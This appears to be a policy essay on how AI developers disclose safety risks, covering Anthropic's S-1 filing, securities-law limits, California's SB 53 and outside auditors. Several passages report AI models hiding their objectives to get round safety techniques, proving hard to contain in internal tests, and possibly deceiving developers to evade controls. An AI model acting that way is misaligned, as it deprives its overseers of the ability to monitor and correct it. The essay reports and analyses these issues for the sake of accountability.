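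Opinions get more protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in one of these documents isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still mislead investors by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. A chief executive who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe doesn't have to include the number. Investors would have a much better case if the company said in the document that it was confident it could control its next model when its own tests suggested it couldn't.

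The law also limits publicity around the sale. Before a company files publicly, it can't offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company can talk to investors, but it can't freely send them written sales material outside the prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for buyers. If the company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the sale and some buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share sale. Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its S-1, which made the company legally answerable for the contents.

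These rules let a company continue to publish the factual information it normally gives its customers, so Anthropic could keep issuing system cards. That exception doesn't cover forecasts by a company selling shares for the first time, so a researcher who predicts what AI will do in five years worries the lawyers more than one who reports a test result. The extinction warnings of September 2026 came after Anthropic had filed confidentially. A lawyer could have objected that they might scare investors away, or that they might excite investors by suggesting the company was close to building something enormously powerful.

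The restrictions are a respectable reason for silence, but they generally end within weeks of the sale. A company that still cites them a year later is staying silent for some other reason.

### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's S-1 filing cover risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also said that AI systems might act harmfully and at scale without anyone directing them, and that a catastrophe caused by AI could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

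Anthropic also warned that a badly aligned model could damage the work meant to make its successors safe, because Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. Its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so the company expected that its ability to measure alignment might decline.

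So Anthropic repeated its warnings where a false statement could cost it money. This counts somewhat against the charge that the warnings are only marketing. But lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, because a company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk that later happens, while investors rarely sue over a disaster that never came. I give more weight to the admission about safety techniques, because it describes something that has already happened and makes the product look worse.

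In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the company had been too reassuring. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, because it wanted to sound like a normal business. In his reading, the core of the business plan was to build AI that builds better AI, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. If he is right, the filing presents the acceleration that METR was measuring as both a danger and a selling point. Anthropic could then gain from exaggerating it as well as from playing it down, which makes an outside estimate more valuable to investors too.

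Anthropic revised its account of this acceleration twice in just over two weeks, as Zinner found by comparing the versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

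Anthropic hasn't explained the change of 2 November, which made it more candid, but fear of lawsuits is a likely reason. Courts have let investors sue over risks that a company described as hypothetical when they had already happened. In 2023, for example, an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. If Anthropic had already missed an acceleration, writing "may not" was legally risky.

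On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Anthropic's policy has two ways of meeting the threshold. The first is that a single model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model didn't seem close to that. The second is that the company sees or expects a year of progress equal to two years at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

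Basing the decision on expectations makes sense. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built the model, so a company that waits for them will act late. But METR's redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders know that Anthropic has reached its own warning threshold, but they can't assess its reasons for saying so. Cotra had already concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had passed the threshold, which at least suggests that the decision wasn't eccentric.

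Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company seems to have disclosed one of its most important safety decisions of the year in an amendment to a prospectus, which few people outside finance would think to read. Anthropic promised further reports. Under its policy, it plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but won't commit to following them alone.

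### Staff fears about unreleased models

Two weeks later, on 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their strongest models were safe to release. According to its unnamed sources, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

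OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, while Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. This reply is consistent with Anthropic's earlier warning, in its filing, about badly aligned models at work inside the company. An investor who read the filing closely would have known that this kind of problem existed.

METR's work can't settle whether those people were right, because its team left in late October without trying any unreleased model, and its favourable judgement about catastrophic risk covered the models of mid-July. Either company could have helped by briefly stating in public whether its strongest model had ever escaped a test environment, how many of its staff used that model, and whether any outsider had tested it. None of this would have revealed how to train the model. Both companies were preparing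 share sales, so their lawyers would have wanted to check every word, but a true statement that matches the prospectus is permitted.

### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, took effect in 2026. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) considers it far weaker than SB 1047, which Anthropic had publicly opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

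The public can't use California's open-records law to obtain those summaries. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not to protect their reputation. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that could be worth $2 trillion.

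Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. So a company might have nothing to report even if every claim in the Axios article were true.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the two testers who doubted that their company could control its next model told the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act, the company couldn't lawfully punish them, even if they had signed a non-disparagement clause. The law wouldn't protect them if they told a newspaper, and their doubt may not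 be specific enough to qualify, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Disclosing more, and hiring auditors

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed pairing a public summary of internal use with confidential detail, which would go further than SB 53. Anthropic's arrangement with METR came fairly close to this for one subject. But it was voluntary, and Anthropic chose the reviewer, could refuse requests and made the final decisions on redactions.

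Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also thought evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. It named the health security group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as two further evaluators.

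Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and it isn't yet clear how much the auditors will publish.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who controls the omissions | Is reputation an accepted reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
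| METR's assessment | METR sees internal data; the public gets its conclusions and some evidence | Anthropic | No, but outsiders can't check |
| S-1 | Everyone gets the facts that matter to investors | Anthropic, subject to the SEC and lawsuits | No, if investors would care |
| SB 53 | State officials get incident reports and summaries of internal risks; the public gets frameworks and model reports | The developer, which must explain its redactions | No |
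| April 2026 proposals | The public gets a summary; regulators and evaluators get the detail | Depends on the rules a government adopts | No |
| White House commitments | Auditors see internal safety work; the public may see little | Not settled | Not settled |

A developer that wants to hide something embarrassing would therefore have to call it something else, most easily a trade secret. SB 53 makes this riskier, because an official might compare the original with the redacted copy. METR's right to disclose that its conclusions depend on redacted evidence also helps, because it stops a company from hiding that something is missing. The strongest safeguard would be to let somebody other than the company decide which redactions are justified.

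The White House wants the auditors in place by the end of December, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January. The first contracts may decide who controls redactions before those standards exist. Investors can sue a company's accountants if they approve false accounts for a share sale, but an AI auditor that approves a dangerous model will risk little more than its reputation unless the contracts or a new law provide otherwise.
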